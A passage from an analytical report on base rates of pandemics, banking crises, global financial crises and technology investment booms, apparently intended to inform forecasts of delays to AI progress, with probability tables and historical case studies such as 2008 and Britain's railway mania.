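*Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (Fortune, 2023) gives a probability slightly higher than the simulation's figure for a pandemic with COVID-19's reported toll.

For a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, about 15% per decade seems reasonable. This is close to the simple count and lies between the estimates from a curve whose rate comes from an unusually quiet period and a simulation that produces too many large pandemics. Anything from 5% to 30% is defensible. For a pandemic on the scale of 1918, the estimates range from 1% to 8%, and the 3.4% from the whole record since 1600 is a fair middle figure.

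### What could change the rate

Most modern pandemics began when a virus passed from animals to people. Hunting, livestock farming and clearing forests all increase contact between people and animals, and Madhav and colleagues cite several studies that found such outbreaks becoming more frequent and more severe. Better testing explains part of the increase, since laboratories now detect small outbreaks that doctors would once have missed. The trend matters less over ten years than over longer periods. If the yearly risk grew by 5% a year instead of staying constant, the simulation's chance of a pandemic with 10 million deaths would be 42% instead of 35% over ten years, and 88% instead of 66% over 25.

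Air travel can spread a disease before anyone notices it. In 2003, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others with SARS, and six of them took international flights. But the 1889 pandemic spread around the world in four months by rail and steamship. Flying has probably shortened the warning time more than it has changed how far a very contagious virus eventually spreads. War can also help a disease spread by displacing people and disrupting efforts to find new cases.

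Vaccines do little to prevent outbreaks but can make them much less deadly. The simulation sets the wait for a vaccine at 180 days or more for a new influenza strain and 120 to 600 days for a SARS-like coronavirus. Even the fastest would arrive after the first wave had closed schools and factories. Newer technology may shorten the wait, but in the overview of the World Bank volume, Bertozzi, Fan and colleagues find that governments have not acted on the lessons of COVID-19 with sustained investment.

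Laboratory accidents have probably caused at least one pandemic. In 1977, an influenza strain appeared that was almost identical to one from around 1950, and most researchers blame a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The pandemic was mild because many older people were already immune, so lists of pandemics often omit it. Scientists first isolated human influenza in 1933, and one accidental pandemic in the 93 years since then gives a chance of about 10% per decade. If COVID-19 also began in a laboratory, which remains disputed, the figure would be 19%. Neither number should be added to the count since 1890, which includes COVID-19 whatever its origin. The simulation leaves accidents out, so its estimates would need to rise to include them. Engineered pathogens, including any designed with the help of AI, are a separate risk that these historical frequencies do not measure.

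The bird influenza H5N1 is the most closely watched animal virus. By late 2025, the World Health Organization had recorded nearly 1,000 human cases since 2003, about half of them fatal. The true fatality rate is probably well below half, because doctors are more likely to test people who are seriously ill. The virus spread to American dairy cattle in 2024, and about 70 people in the United States had caught it by the end of 2025, most of them with mild symptoms. It was not spreading steadily from person to person.

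An H5N1 pandemic would be one of the influenza pandemics already counted in the base rate, so H5N1 does not need its own line in the table. Its spread among mammals is still a reason to set the estimate somewhat above the average. If this spread raised the rate of influenza pandemics by half for the next ten years, the chance of a pandemic with at least a million deaths would rise from 25% to about 33%.

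### From an outbreak to a disrupted economy

An epidemic's death toll is a poor guide to its economic damage. SARS caused only 774 reported deaths in 2003 but cost $54 billion, according to Higgins's *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases*. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about a million people, yet most businesses stayed open. In 2020, the world economy shrank by about 3% because governments closed workplaces and borders and many people stayed at home by choice.

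Four pandemics since 1890 have killed about a million people or more, and only the one in 2020 caused a worldwide shutdown. One event in 137 years gives a 7% chance per decade, with a plausible range from 1% to 25%. Another method is to multiply the 25% chance of a pandemic that deadly by the chance that governments and the public would respond as they did in 2020. If the second chance were one in two, the result would be about 12%. Governments now have a precedent for closing the economy, and more people can work from home, but many voters would resist a second closure. About 10% is a reasonable compromise between the two estimates.

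Even another pandemic like COVID-19 might not delay AI by a year. The time horizon of AI agents kept growing at its usual pace throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. Lockdowns increased demand for online services, and most chip factories kept running. A pandemic would have to be considerably worse to cause a one-year delay, for instance by making so many technicians ill or afraid to come to work that chip factories and power stations could not operate. The 1918 influenza killed many people of working age, whereas COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old.

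The 3.4% chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 is therefore a better starting point for AI forecasts than the 15% chance of another COVID-19. The delay from such a pandemic could also outlast its first waves. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves*, a study of past influenza pandemics, found that further outbreaks followed for years and in some places doubled the death toll over the next decade. The simulation by Madhav and colleagues leaves out these later deaths because it covers only the acute phase.

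## How often a country has a banking crisis

Banking crises are much more common than great-power wars or severe pandemics. Economists have recorded hundreds of them, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate their rate from only two or three events. But experts disagree about which events to count, and the four approaches compared here give a typical country a 17% to 29% chance of a crisis over ten years.

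A systemic banking crisis is severe distress across a country's banking system, usually with large government intervention. All four lists count each country separately, so one worldwide panic can add a dozen or more crises to a list.

### Four ways to list crises

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used written histories going back to 1800 for their book *This Time Is Different* (2009). *Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs* (Jamilov, König and colleagues, 2026) summarises Reinhart and Rogoff's rule for what counts as a banking crisis. A crisis occurs if bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, lead the government to close, merge or take over even one institution. Without runs, a crisis still occurs if the government props up an important institution to stop trouble from spreading.

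Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, use numerical thresholds. They require significant distress in the banking system and at least three of six government measures:

- freezing deposits or temporarily closing the banks
- nationalising important banks
- spending at least 3% of GDP on restructuring banks
- lending banks emergency cash, known as liquidity support, worth at least 5% of their deposits and foreign liabilities
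- guaranteeing banks' debts on a large scale
- buying bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP

Very heavy losses count as a crisis on their own, such as when banks holding a fifth of the system's assets close. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the thresholds rest on judgement, and they list borderline cases.

The latest edition of the banking crisis database lists 164 crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline ones. The previous edition, Laeven and Valencia (2020), ran to 2017 and listed 151. At least eight of the 13 additions began before 2018, so the previous edition omitted them. Most of these omitted crises were in oil exporters such as Angola and Azerbaijan, where the fall in oil prices from late 2014 damaged the banks. The latest edition may also have missed some recent crises.

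*Banking Crises without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020) starts from bank share prices, because shareholders are the first to lose money when loans go bad. It counts a crisis if bank shares fall by more than 30% and many banks fail, or if creditors suddenly withdraw funds from a large part of the system. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 countries since 1950. Bank shares fell that far 112 times in its sample, but only 41 of those falls came with widespread bank failures.

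Bank share prices can reveal crises that looked quiet at the time. Canada had no banking panic in the Great Depression and only one bank failed, yet by one estimate more than 40% of the loans at its largest bank had gone bad. Japan's major banks were close to insolvency for years before creditors panicked in late 1997, and Laeven and Valencia date the crisis to that year. On average, bank shares had fallen by 30% about seven months before a panic began.

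Jamilov and colleagues count only runs by ordinary depositors. They found 405 in 192 countries from 1800 to 2024, and 214 of these appear on none of the earlier lists. They call a run systemic if deposits across the whole country shrank around the same time.

These rules can give very different histories of the same country. For Britain since 1970, Laeven and Valencia list one crisis, in 2007. Baron and colleagues list three, starting in 1973, 1991 and 2008, and Reinhart and Rogoff add two more, in 1984 and 1995. Reinhart and Rogoff treat the trouble among American banks in the 1980s as one crisis from 1984 to 1991, Baron and colleagues treat it as two crises, and Laeven and Valencia treat it as a borderline case in 1988.

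### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of all deposits, from Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American technology start-ups. The bank failed. Signature Bank failed within days and First Republic in May. Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, also failed in March, and UBS took it over.

Laeven and Valencia exclude both the United States and Switzerland. The three American banks held only 2.0% of US deposits, and liquidity support peaked at about 1% of US banks' liabilities. Switzerland came closer to qualifying. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets, and the central bank lent 168 billion francs, or 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5% threshold.

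Even passing 5% would have satisfied only one of the six measures, and the rule requires three. The Swiss government did not freeze deposits, nationalise the bank or spend money on restructuring it. It guaranteed UBS against some losses, but only on one bank's assets. Still, Laeven and Valencia list Switzerland as a borderline case in 2008, when liquidity support peaked at 4.6% and the rescue cost 1.1% of GDP. Leaving out 2023 altogether was a judgement call, and another researcher could reasonably have included it.

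On a literal reading of Reinhart and Rogoff's rule, both countries had a crisis in 2023. The list by Baron and colleagues stops in 2016, and people could disagree about whether the 2023 failures were widespread enough to meet their rule.

Jamilov and colleagues classify both runs as systemic because total deposits fell, by 6.0% in the United States and 1.6% in Switzerland. Rising interest rates, however, also gave savers a reason to move money out of banks. By the same test, the American runs of 2007 and 2008 were not systemic, because total deposits kept growing. The panic in those years was mostly among banks' large professional lenders, whom Jamilov and colleagues leave out.

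The run list alone is not enough to forecast economic damage. The 2008 crisis led to a deep recession, but the bank failures of 2023 did not. The 2023 failures also did not visibly slow AI, even though Silicon Valley Bank had close ties to the technology industry.

### The chance over ten years

The table divides the number of crises on each list by the country-years it covers, then applies the Poisson formula.

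| List | Period | Events | Country-years | Yearly rate | Typical country, ten years | Rich country, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 1800–2014 | 303 | 12,606 | 2.4% | 21% | 26% |
| Laeven and Valencia | 1970–2025 | 164 | 8,736 | 1.9% | 17% | 16% |
| Baron and colleagues | 1870–2016 | 224 | 6,608 | 3.4% | 29% | 30% |
| Jamilov and colleagues (runs) | 1800–2024 | 405 | About 16,900 | 2.4% | 21% | 20% |

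The figure of 8,736 is based on the assumption that Laeven and Valencia still cover the 156 countries that Jamilov and colleagues say were in an earlier edition. The average describes a typical country fairly well because a few crisis-prone states do not dominate it. If 164 crises had struck 156 countries at random, about 14 countries would have had three or more. Only five did, and Argentina had the most, with four.

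Jamilov and colleagues start some countries' records at their first known run or crisis, which pushes the rate up, just as starting a count of world wars in 1914 does. With a wider set of country-years, their rate falls to about 1.6% a year, or 15% over a decade.

The rich-country figures come from different samples. Reinhart and Rogoff's 26% (3.0% a year) and Baron and colleagues' 30% (3.5% a year) both use 858 country-years since 1950 that Greenwood and colleagues analysed. Those are the years covered by both lists and by a third, which includes only 17 countries, all rich today. The rate for runs, 2.2% a year, covers the richest quarter of countries since 1933.

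The 16% ten-year chance for Laeven and Valencia comes from crises in 18 western European countries, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. These 23 countries had 23 crises in 1,288 country-years, or 1.8% a year. Leaving out the four borderline crises lowers the ten-year chance to 14%. Adding crises in the United States and Switzerland in 2023 would instead raise it to 18%.

The estimate of 1.8% a year is less precise than 23 crises would suggest, because 17 of them began in 2007 or 2008 as part of one global crisis. The other six would give a ten-year chance of about 5%. None of the 23 countries has had a crisis since 2008. At 1.8% a year they should have had seven, but a long gap is weaker evidence of lower risk when crises come in waves.

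For AI, the United States matters more than the average rich country, but its own record is too short to give a precise estimate. Laeven and Valencia list two American crises in 56 years, which gives a 30% chance of a crisis per decade. With the Jeffreys prior, the plausible range runs from 10% to 63%. Dropping the borderline crisis of 1988 lowers the 30% estimate to 16%.

The rich-country rates are a better guide. A reasonable estimate of a single country's chance of a banking crisis in a given decade is about 16% for crises that meet Laeven and Valencia's thresholds, and 25% to 30% for the broader banking trouble on the other two crisis lists.

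### How much output a crisis costs

Laeven and Valencia compare each country's GDP with its pre-crisis trend. They add up the shortfalls over four years, beginning with the year the crisis starts, and express the total as a share of one year's GDP. The median loss is about 32% in high-income countries and 11% elsewhere. A loss of 32% means output averaged 8% below trend over the four years.

The losses vary widely. The United States lost 30% of a year's GDP after 2007, while Ireland lost 108% after 2008 and Switzerland lost nothing. Laeven and Valencia suggest that losses are larger in rich countries because their financial systems are larger, so disrupting them does more harm to the rest of the economy.

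They also warn that the banking crisis did not cause all of the loss. Azerbaijan's loss of 90% after 2015 partly reflects the collapse in oil prices, which would have hurt the country even with sound banks. The method may also exaggerate losses after a boom. If borrowing had pushed GDP above a sustainable level for several years, the trend would be too high, and some of the "lost" output would not have lasted even without a crisis.

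Bank runs with no apparent economic cause give some idea of how much harm banking trouble does by itself. In Auckland in 1893, teenagers jostled a woman outside a savings bank and she stumbled. People mistook the crowd that gathered for a run, and a real run followed. Jamilov and colleagues found 27 systemic runs without an underlying economic or banking problem, and GDP still fell by about 5% afterwards. Five years after systemic runs in general, GDP was about 9% below its earlier trend.

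This suggests that a run can do serious damage even when the banks are sound, though historians may have missed weaknesses that depositors noticed. Baron and colleagues also find that bank losses can do harm without a run. Three years after bank shares fell by at least 30% with no panic, GDP was 2.9% lower.

### Calm decades and dangerous booms

A constant rate fits banking crises poorly. At 2.4% a year, 50 countries would have had about 36 runs between 1940 and 1969. The list by Jamilov and colleagues has seven worldwide, none in Europe or North America. Even if runs always came in waves of ten countries, the chance of no wave in those thirty years at that rate would be under 3%.

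One common explanation is that governments in those decades tightly controlled bank lending and the flow of money across borders. Deposit insurance, which the United States introduced in 1933, may also have helped. Jamilov and colleagues associate its introduction with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a systemic run. Yet since 1933, runs have been three times as common in countries with deposit insurance as in those without it, perhaps because countries with fragile banks are more likely to adopt it.

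Most rich countries have since dropped the strict controls, so the record since 1970 matches the present better than one that includes the calm decades. However, banks have had to hold more capital since 2008, and Laeven and Valencia say this is partly why no wave of crises followed COVID-19.

The risk also changes from year to year within a country. Greenwood and colleagues tested whether booms in borrowing and asset prices predict a crisis, using data from 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and the crisis dates from Baron and colleagues. They define a country as being in the "red zone" if both debt and asset prices have risen fast over the previous three years.

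| Red zone | Rise in debt over three years | Rise in prices after inflation | Crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | More than 9 percentage points of GDP | Shares up more than 30% | 45% |
| Household | More than 7.6 percentage points of GDP | Homes up more than 13.5% | 37% |

In normal times, when neither debt nor prices were rising fast, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. Fast growth in both together makes a boom dangerous. When business debt grew fast but share prices rose only moderately, the chance was 19%. When share prices soared but debt growth was in the middle of its range, it was 11%.

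The 45% comes from only 75 country-years, and it reflects fewer separate crises than country-years followed by a crisis, because several of those years often precede the same one. The result does not depend on hindsight about 2008, since the business figures barely change if the data end in 2000. Setting the thresholds with only the information available at the time weakens the effect slightly.

More than half the time, a country in the business red zone had no crisis in the next three years, and 36% of crises came without either warning. Booms abroad also raise a country's risk. Germany was nowhere near the red zone in 2007, but so many other countries were in it that the model gave Germany a 37% chance of a crisis within three years, and one began in 2008.

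The warning matters less over ten years because current conditions do little to predict crises in the later years. Suppose that after three years the risk returns to the sample's average of 4% a year. A country in the business red zone today would then have a 58% chance of a crisis within a decade, compared with 30% for a country in normal conditions. That is about twice the risk, compared with more than six times over three years.

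The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, just before its last crisis. Greenwood and colleagues' data end in 2016, so they don't cover the current AI boom. For the business signal to be on at the end of 2026, share prices would need to have risen by more than 30% after inflation since the end of 2023. Company debt would also need to have grown by roughly $3 trillion more than it needed to keep pace with the economy.

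The debt condition is harder to meet, because companies that pay for data centres out of profits do not add to debt. The historical chance of a crisis within three years is 45% if both share prices and debt have passed their thresholds, and between 9% and 19% if only share prices have, depending on how fast debt has grown.

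## Global financial crises and the funding of technology

When one country has a banking crisis, technology companies elsewhere can usually still raise money. In a global financial crisis, banks in many large economies are in trouble at once, so technology companies have few other sources of funding. Global crises are much rarer than national ones. There have been between two and six since 1870, depending on how much of the world economy must be affected for a crisis to count as global, so the chance of another in ten years is between 12% and 33%.

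### Measuring how global a crisis was

Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in *Banking Crises*, study 66 countries that produce about 90% of world output. For each year since 1900, they calculate the share of that output that comes from countries in a banking crisis, so a crisis in Germany counts far more than one in Honduras. The share was highest in the Great Depression. It also rose around the Panic of 1907 and the outbreak of the First World War, in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2007–08.

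Their chart is less useful for counting separate events. It averages over three years, so a one-year panic appears at a third of its true height, while Japan's ten-year crisis appears at full height. It also adds together slow crises with different causes, such as those among American savings banks from 1984, Nordic banks around 1990 and Japanese banks from 1992. A count of global crises should include only national crises that began at about the same time.

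The table applies that rule to the main candidates, using GDP estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work Reinhart and Rogoff also use. The shares are rough, especially before 1900.

| Wave | Main countries in crisis | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | United States, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy | Just over 20% |
| 1890–93 | Britain and Argentina in 1890; United States, Italy and Australia in 1893 | 28% |
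| 1907 | United States, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Denmark | 27% |
| 1930–31 | United States, Germany, France, Italy, much of central Europe | Over 40% |
| Early 1980s | Mexico, Argentina, Chile and some of their neighbours | Under 10% |
| 1997–98 | Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, Philippines | 6% |
| 2007–08 | United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, Spain and four smaller European countries | 38% |

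The ten-year probability depends on the cut-off used to define a global financial crisis. The next table uses a record length of about 150 years and shows the middle 90% of plausible values under the Jeffreys prior.

| Minimum share of world output | Crises that qualify | Chance per decade | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1931, 2008 | 12% | 4–31% |
| 25% | 1890–93, 1907, 1931, 2008 | 23% | 11–43% |
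| 20% | 1873, 1890–93, 1907, 1931, 2008 | 28% | 14–48% |

Only 1931 and 2008 are secure cases. A strict list would leave Britain out of the 1890–93 wave, because the Bank of England organised a rescue of Barings, the London bank at the centre of the 1890 crisis, before depositors panicked. The wave would then fall just below 20%. Some lists add Germany to the 1907 wave, which would raise it to about 35%.

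The position of 1873 depends on how countries are weighted. Reinhart and Rogoff use each country's share of output in 1913 for the whole nineteenth century. The American share of world output was much larger in 1913 than in 1873, so those weights would raise the 1873 wave from just over 20% to about a third. Leaving out China and India, which had few modern banks but produced almost 30% of world output in 1870, would have a similar effect.

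A sixth candidate is 1914, when the outbreak of war closed stock exchanges around the world. Including it would raise the 28% to 33%, but a forecaster who also counts great-power wars would then count the same shock twice.

### Why 2008 qualifies and the regional waves do not

Laeven and Valencia see several waves in their list of crises since 1970, including those in Latin America in the early 1980s, in the former Soviet Union and in Asia. They single out the 2008 wave because it was large and hit many high-income countries. Latin America produced less than a tenth of world output, so even a crisis in every country there would not have met the lowest cut-off.

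The Latin American crisis could have spread, however. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their entire capital, and they avoided collapse partly because regulators let them postpone recognising their losses. The 2008 crisis began in the United States and reached the other large rich economies within months, because European banks held many of the same mortgage investments and relied on short-term dollar loans.

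The 1997 Asian crisis is harder to classify if Japan and China are included, because its share rises from 6% to about 25%, close to that of 1907. Japan had a banking panic that year, and Reinhart and Rogoff note that China also had a costly banking crisis at around the same time, caused by loans to bankrupt state companies. But Japan's banking problems had begun years earlier and China's were domestic in origin, so the three crises had largely separate causes. Banks in North America and western Europe mostly kept lending.

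### Credit booms that cross borders

The economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor built the Macrohistory Database, the best long record of credit. By Jamilov and colleagues' count, it contains 88 banking crises in 18 countries from 1870 to 2020, a rate of 3.3% per country per year. At least ten of them began in 2007 and 2008. If crises began independently of one another, a two-year period would have about 1.2 on average, and the chance of ten or more in a given two years would be about one in two million.

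Financial crises cluster across countries because the booms that precede them do too. In *Global Financial Cycles and Risk Premiums* (2019), Jordà, Schularick, Taylor and Felix Ward studied 17 rich countries over 150 years. They found that credit, house prices and share prices had moved together across borders more closely in the previous three decades than ever before. They attribute much of the shared movement in share prices to changes in investors' appetite for risk, which American interest rates strongly influence.

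A forecaster cannot get the chance of a global crisis by multiplying national probabilities together, because that treats crises in the large economies as independent. Global crises would almost never happen if that were true, and would be as likely as national ones if the large economies always had crises at the same time.

The years since 1970 contain one global crisis, which gives a 16% chance per decade, below the 23% to 28% from the record since 1870. The recent record therefore doesn't show that closer links between countries have raised the risk, though they might have. One event is also too few to show that the risk has fallen.

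### How a crisis reaches technology companies

In a financial crisis, bank lending shrinks first. Credit falls by roughly 30% after a systemic bank run, according to Jamilov and colleagues. Output falls twice as much in countries where companies depend on banks as in countries where they can sell bonds and shares, such as the United States. Software start-ups seldom depend on bank loans because they have little that a bank would accept as security, but companies that build data centres and chip factories borrow more.

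A financial crisis can also cut companies off from bond and share markets. American companies with weak credit ratings sold about two-thirds fewer bonds in 2008 than in 2007, although sales recovered in 2009. Only six companies backed by venture capital went public in 2008, down from 86 in 2007.

A closed share market also cuts off venture capital, the money that specialist funds invest in young companies. These funds repay their own investors when the companies list or are sold. In the National Venture Capital Association's *2009 Venture Investment Declines to Lowest Levels in More Than a Decade* (2010), the association's president said that the industry had "no choice but to slow the investment pace". He blamed the difficulty of selling companies and the troubles of the funds' investors, which include pension funds and university endowments.

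A company with enough cash doesn't need to raise money in any of these markets, but its managers may still delay investment. Google was highly profitable throughout the crisis and had billions of dollars in the bank, yet it cut capital spending, much of it on data centres, from $2.4 billion in 2008 to $0.8 billion in 2009. Its research spending rose slightly. In 2010 it made $4.0 billion of capital investments, although nearly half of that went on an office building in New York. Google's cash therefore did not prevent cuts to construction, which matters more than research for the supply of computing power.

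### Technology funding from 2008 to 2010

Some kinds of technology spending fell much more than others. The figures for company research come from the National Science Foundation and those for chip-making equipment from the trade association SEMI.

| Spending | Before | Low point | Fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment, US | $28.3 billion (2008) | $17.7 billion (2009) | 37% | About 2011 |
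| Company research and development, US | $291 billion (2008) | $279 billion (2010) | 4% | 2011 |
| Chip-making equipment, worldwide | $43 billion (2007) | $16 billion (2009) | 63% | Almost complete in 2010 |
| Google's capital spending | $2.4 billion (2008) | $0.8 billion (2009) | 66% | 2010 |

The Associated Press (2010) reported that venture investment in 2009 was the lowest since 1997 and that the number of deals fell from 3,985 to 2,795. Xconomy's *New Surveys Suggest Venture Investing Reset at Lower Level in 2009* (2010) cites a separate Dow Jones count, in which investment fell 31% to $21.4 billion.

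New companies had the most trouble. First investments in a company fell to their lowest level since the NVCA's records began in 1995. SSTI (2010), an American non-profit that tracks technology funding, explains that many funds used their money to support companies they had already invested in. A forecaster who looked only at total investment would miss this fall, and its effect on technology may take years to appear.

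The amount the funds raised fell much further than the amount they invested. They raised $8.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2009, compared with $25 billion in the same period of 2008, according to Cambridge Associates' *U.S. Market Commentary* (2009). Quarterly fundraising fell from $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2009 to $1.6 billion in the third (Thomson Reuters, 2009). Funds could keep investing because they still had unused money that their backers had promised in earlier years. A crisis that lasted three or four years would have exhausted that reserve.

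The recovery began within a year. Venture funds invested $7.7 billion in the first half of 2009, about $10 billion in the second half and $11.4 billion in the first half of 2010, according to PwC's *Venture Capital Investing Increases 50 Percent in Dollars in the First Half* (2010). By mid-2010 they had invested about $13 billion less than they would have at the 2008 pace, a shortfall of just under six months of investment at that pace. SSTI (2011) reported that the funds' returns began to improve in the second half of 2010.

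Chip-making equipment came closest to a full year's delay. In 2008 and 2009 together, chip companies bought about $40 billion less equipment than they would have at the 2007 rate, a drop equal to nearly a year's purchases. The banking crisis did not cause all of this drop, because memory-chip makers had already built too many factories and were cutting back before the worst of the crisis. The supply of chips held up better than investment in new factories, with worldwide chip sales falling 9% in 2009 and reaching a record in 2010.

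Financial strength determined which chip companies kept investing. Qimonda, a German memory maker, filed for insolvency in January 2009. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, increased its capital spending from $1.9 billion in 2008 to $2.7 billion in 2009 and $5.9 billion in 2010.

Technology spending recovered faster than the banks did. Laeven and Valencia treat a crisis as over once GDP and bank credit have both begun at least two years of growth, and by that measure many crises in high-income countries last five years or more. Public research can suffer later still. Reinhart and Rogoff find that government debt rises by an average of 86% in the three years after a banking crisis, which leaves less room for research in later budgets. In 2009, however, the American government gave its research agencies billions of extra dollars in stimulus money.

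The years 2008 to 2010 are a poor guide to how a financial crisis would affect AI now, because AI research was cheap then. Even in 2012, a research team trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that helped set off the modern AI boom, on two graphics cards made for video games, so a slump in venture funding could hardly have delayed it. Companies that now need tens of billions of dollars for data centres have much more to lose if investors withdraw.

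### Japan in the 1990s

Japan shows that a financial crisis in a country at the forefront of technology can have little effect on technology elsewhere. Japanese companies made about half of the world's chips by value in 1988. Japan's property and share prices then collapsed, which set off its long banking crisis.

Japanese companies cut research spending by about 8% between 1991 and 1994, but their spending had passed its earlier peak by 1996. Japan's share of world chip sales fell below a third by the end of the decade. The banking crisis contributed to this decline, but South Korean companies had also become strong competitors in memory chips, and American companies dominated processors for personal computers.

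Worldwide chip sales more than tripled between 1992 and 2000, from about $60 billion to $204 billion, and American venture investment reached about $100 billion in 2000. Customers bought from other suppliers, and investors backed companies in other countries. South Korea's 1997 crisis also had a limited effect. It pushed LG into selling its chip business to its rival Hyundai, but the world did not run short of memory chips.

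In both cases the main customers were abroad and still had money to spend. A crisis in the United States would hit the customers and investors as well as the companies that make the technology. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but a banking crisis there would probably do less harm to AI than one in the United States, because TSMC can pay for new factories from its sales to American companies.

### Could foreign capital replace American money?

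The United States had a banking crisis in all five waves of global financial crisis in the cut-off table. The chance of a severe American crisis therefore mostly overlaps with the chance of a global one, and adding the two would count much of the same risk twice. American crises that did not spread abroad, such as the savings-bank failures of the 1980s, have been less of a threat to technology.

American investors provide a smaller share of technology funding than they once did, which weakens the case for worrying only about an American or global crisis. When OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, the initial backers included SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and MGX, a fund from Abu Dhabi. If American banks and venture funds pulled back, investors in the Gulf and Asia could buy stakes at lower prices and keep construction going.

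In November 2007, at the start of the last global financial crisis, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund put $7.5 billion into the American bank Citigroup. Singapore's state funds invested in Citigroup and Merrill Lynch soon afterwards. These investments did not prevent the panic of 2008. The price of oil then fell from above $140 a barrel in July to below $40 in December, which cut the Gulf states' income just as American companies most needed outside money. SoftBank has a different weakness, since it borrows heavily to invest and would find it harder to borrow when credit is scarce.

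Foreign capital is therefore better protection against a moderate American crisis than against a global one. For a crisis severe enough to delay AI by a year, the strict count, which includes only 1931 and 2008, is a better starting point than the broader counts. It gives a 12% chance per decade. The 2008 crisis only approached the one-year threshold, which is a reason to lower that estimate, but the same fall in investment would do more damage now because progress in AI depends on such expensive construction.

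## Railways, telecoms and how often technology booms crash

Investors can stop funding a technology even when the banks are sound, if they decide they have paid too much for it. In an investment mania, investment in a new technology and the prices of related assets rise faster than its earnings. When an American industry's share prices have doubled in two years and far outpaced the market, they crash within the next two years about half the time. Construction can keep growing for years after share prices peak, so the date of a stock-market crash is a poor guide to when physical investment will fall.

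### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, and by 1843 the country had about 2,000 miles of line. A railway company needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, so the mileage that Parliament authorised each year is a good measure of investors' enthusiasm. The figures in the table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

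| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | – | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 |
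| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s began with good harvests, low interest rates and rising profits. Passenger receipts on the ten largest railways grew by 41% between 1843 and 1846, according to *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012). Promoters rushed in, and *The Times* counted 1,263 new railway projects in 1845. Few of the investors were gullible amateurs, contrary to legend. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) found from share subscription lists that women and clergymen pledged only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants pledged 31%.

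Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845. Odlyzko's index fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849, and Campbell and Turner's fell 66% between August 1845 and April 1850. The decline was slow, with prices only 18% below their peak at the end of November 1845. It was confined to railways. Campbell's index of 22 large companies in other industries was only 3% lower at the end of 1850 than when railway shares peaked.

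Physical investment in railways peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did, at more than twice Britain's military spending. Companies opened the most new track, 1,400 miles, in 1848. Even in 1850, with share prices near their low, they spent more on railways than in any year before the mania. Investment levelled off in 1852 at £9.7 million, 78% below its peak.

Building continued because investors had paid a 10% deposit and companies could demand the rest in instalments over the following years. Once work was under way, finishing a line for a small return was also better than abandoning it for nothing. Many lines were never started. Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles from 1844 to 1848, but the network grew by only 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. Odlyzko's estimate that companies had built about 60% by 1852 is higher than these figures imply because it includes the 2,000 miles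 already open.

The new lines cost about 50% more than planned and earned 30% to 40% less. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough information to see that railways as a whole could not pay the returns they hoped for. Campbell judges investors less harshly. He finds that they predicted dividends well for the next few years but not beyond, and that railway shares were priced in line with other shares after allowing for growth over those years. On either view, the crash came even though experienced investors had been confident.

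*Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) reports that Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner are less positive about the mania than its defenders, who usually argue that although investors lost money, Britain gained a railway network.

### The internet and telecoms boom of 1996–2002

A 1996 law opened American telecommunications to more competition just as the internet was spreading and new equipment was making it far cheaper to send data through optical fibre. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) date the industry's boom from 1997 and its bust from 2000. They argue that these changes in law and technology made demand very hard to forecast.

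The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, stood at about 1,050 at the start of 1996. It peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and fell to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, a drop of 78%. It did not regain its peak until 2015.

Capital spending by American telecoms companies more than doubled between 1996 and 2000, to roughly $120 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. By 2003 it had fallen by about half. Noam (2006) also reports that investment halved, and says the industry stabilised in 2004. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks cost around $100 billion. European phone companies spent a similar amount on licences for mobile internet, but that money went to governments rather than into building networks.

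Telecoms investment peaked in the same year as telecoms share prices, whereas railway investment kept rising for two years after railway share prices peaked. The telecoms companies were paying for construction by selling new bonds and shares, so they ran short of money soon after investors stopped buying. The railway companies could still collect instalments from their existing subscribers, even those who regretted subscribing.

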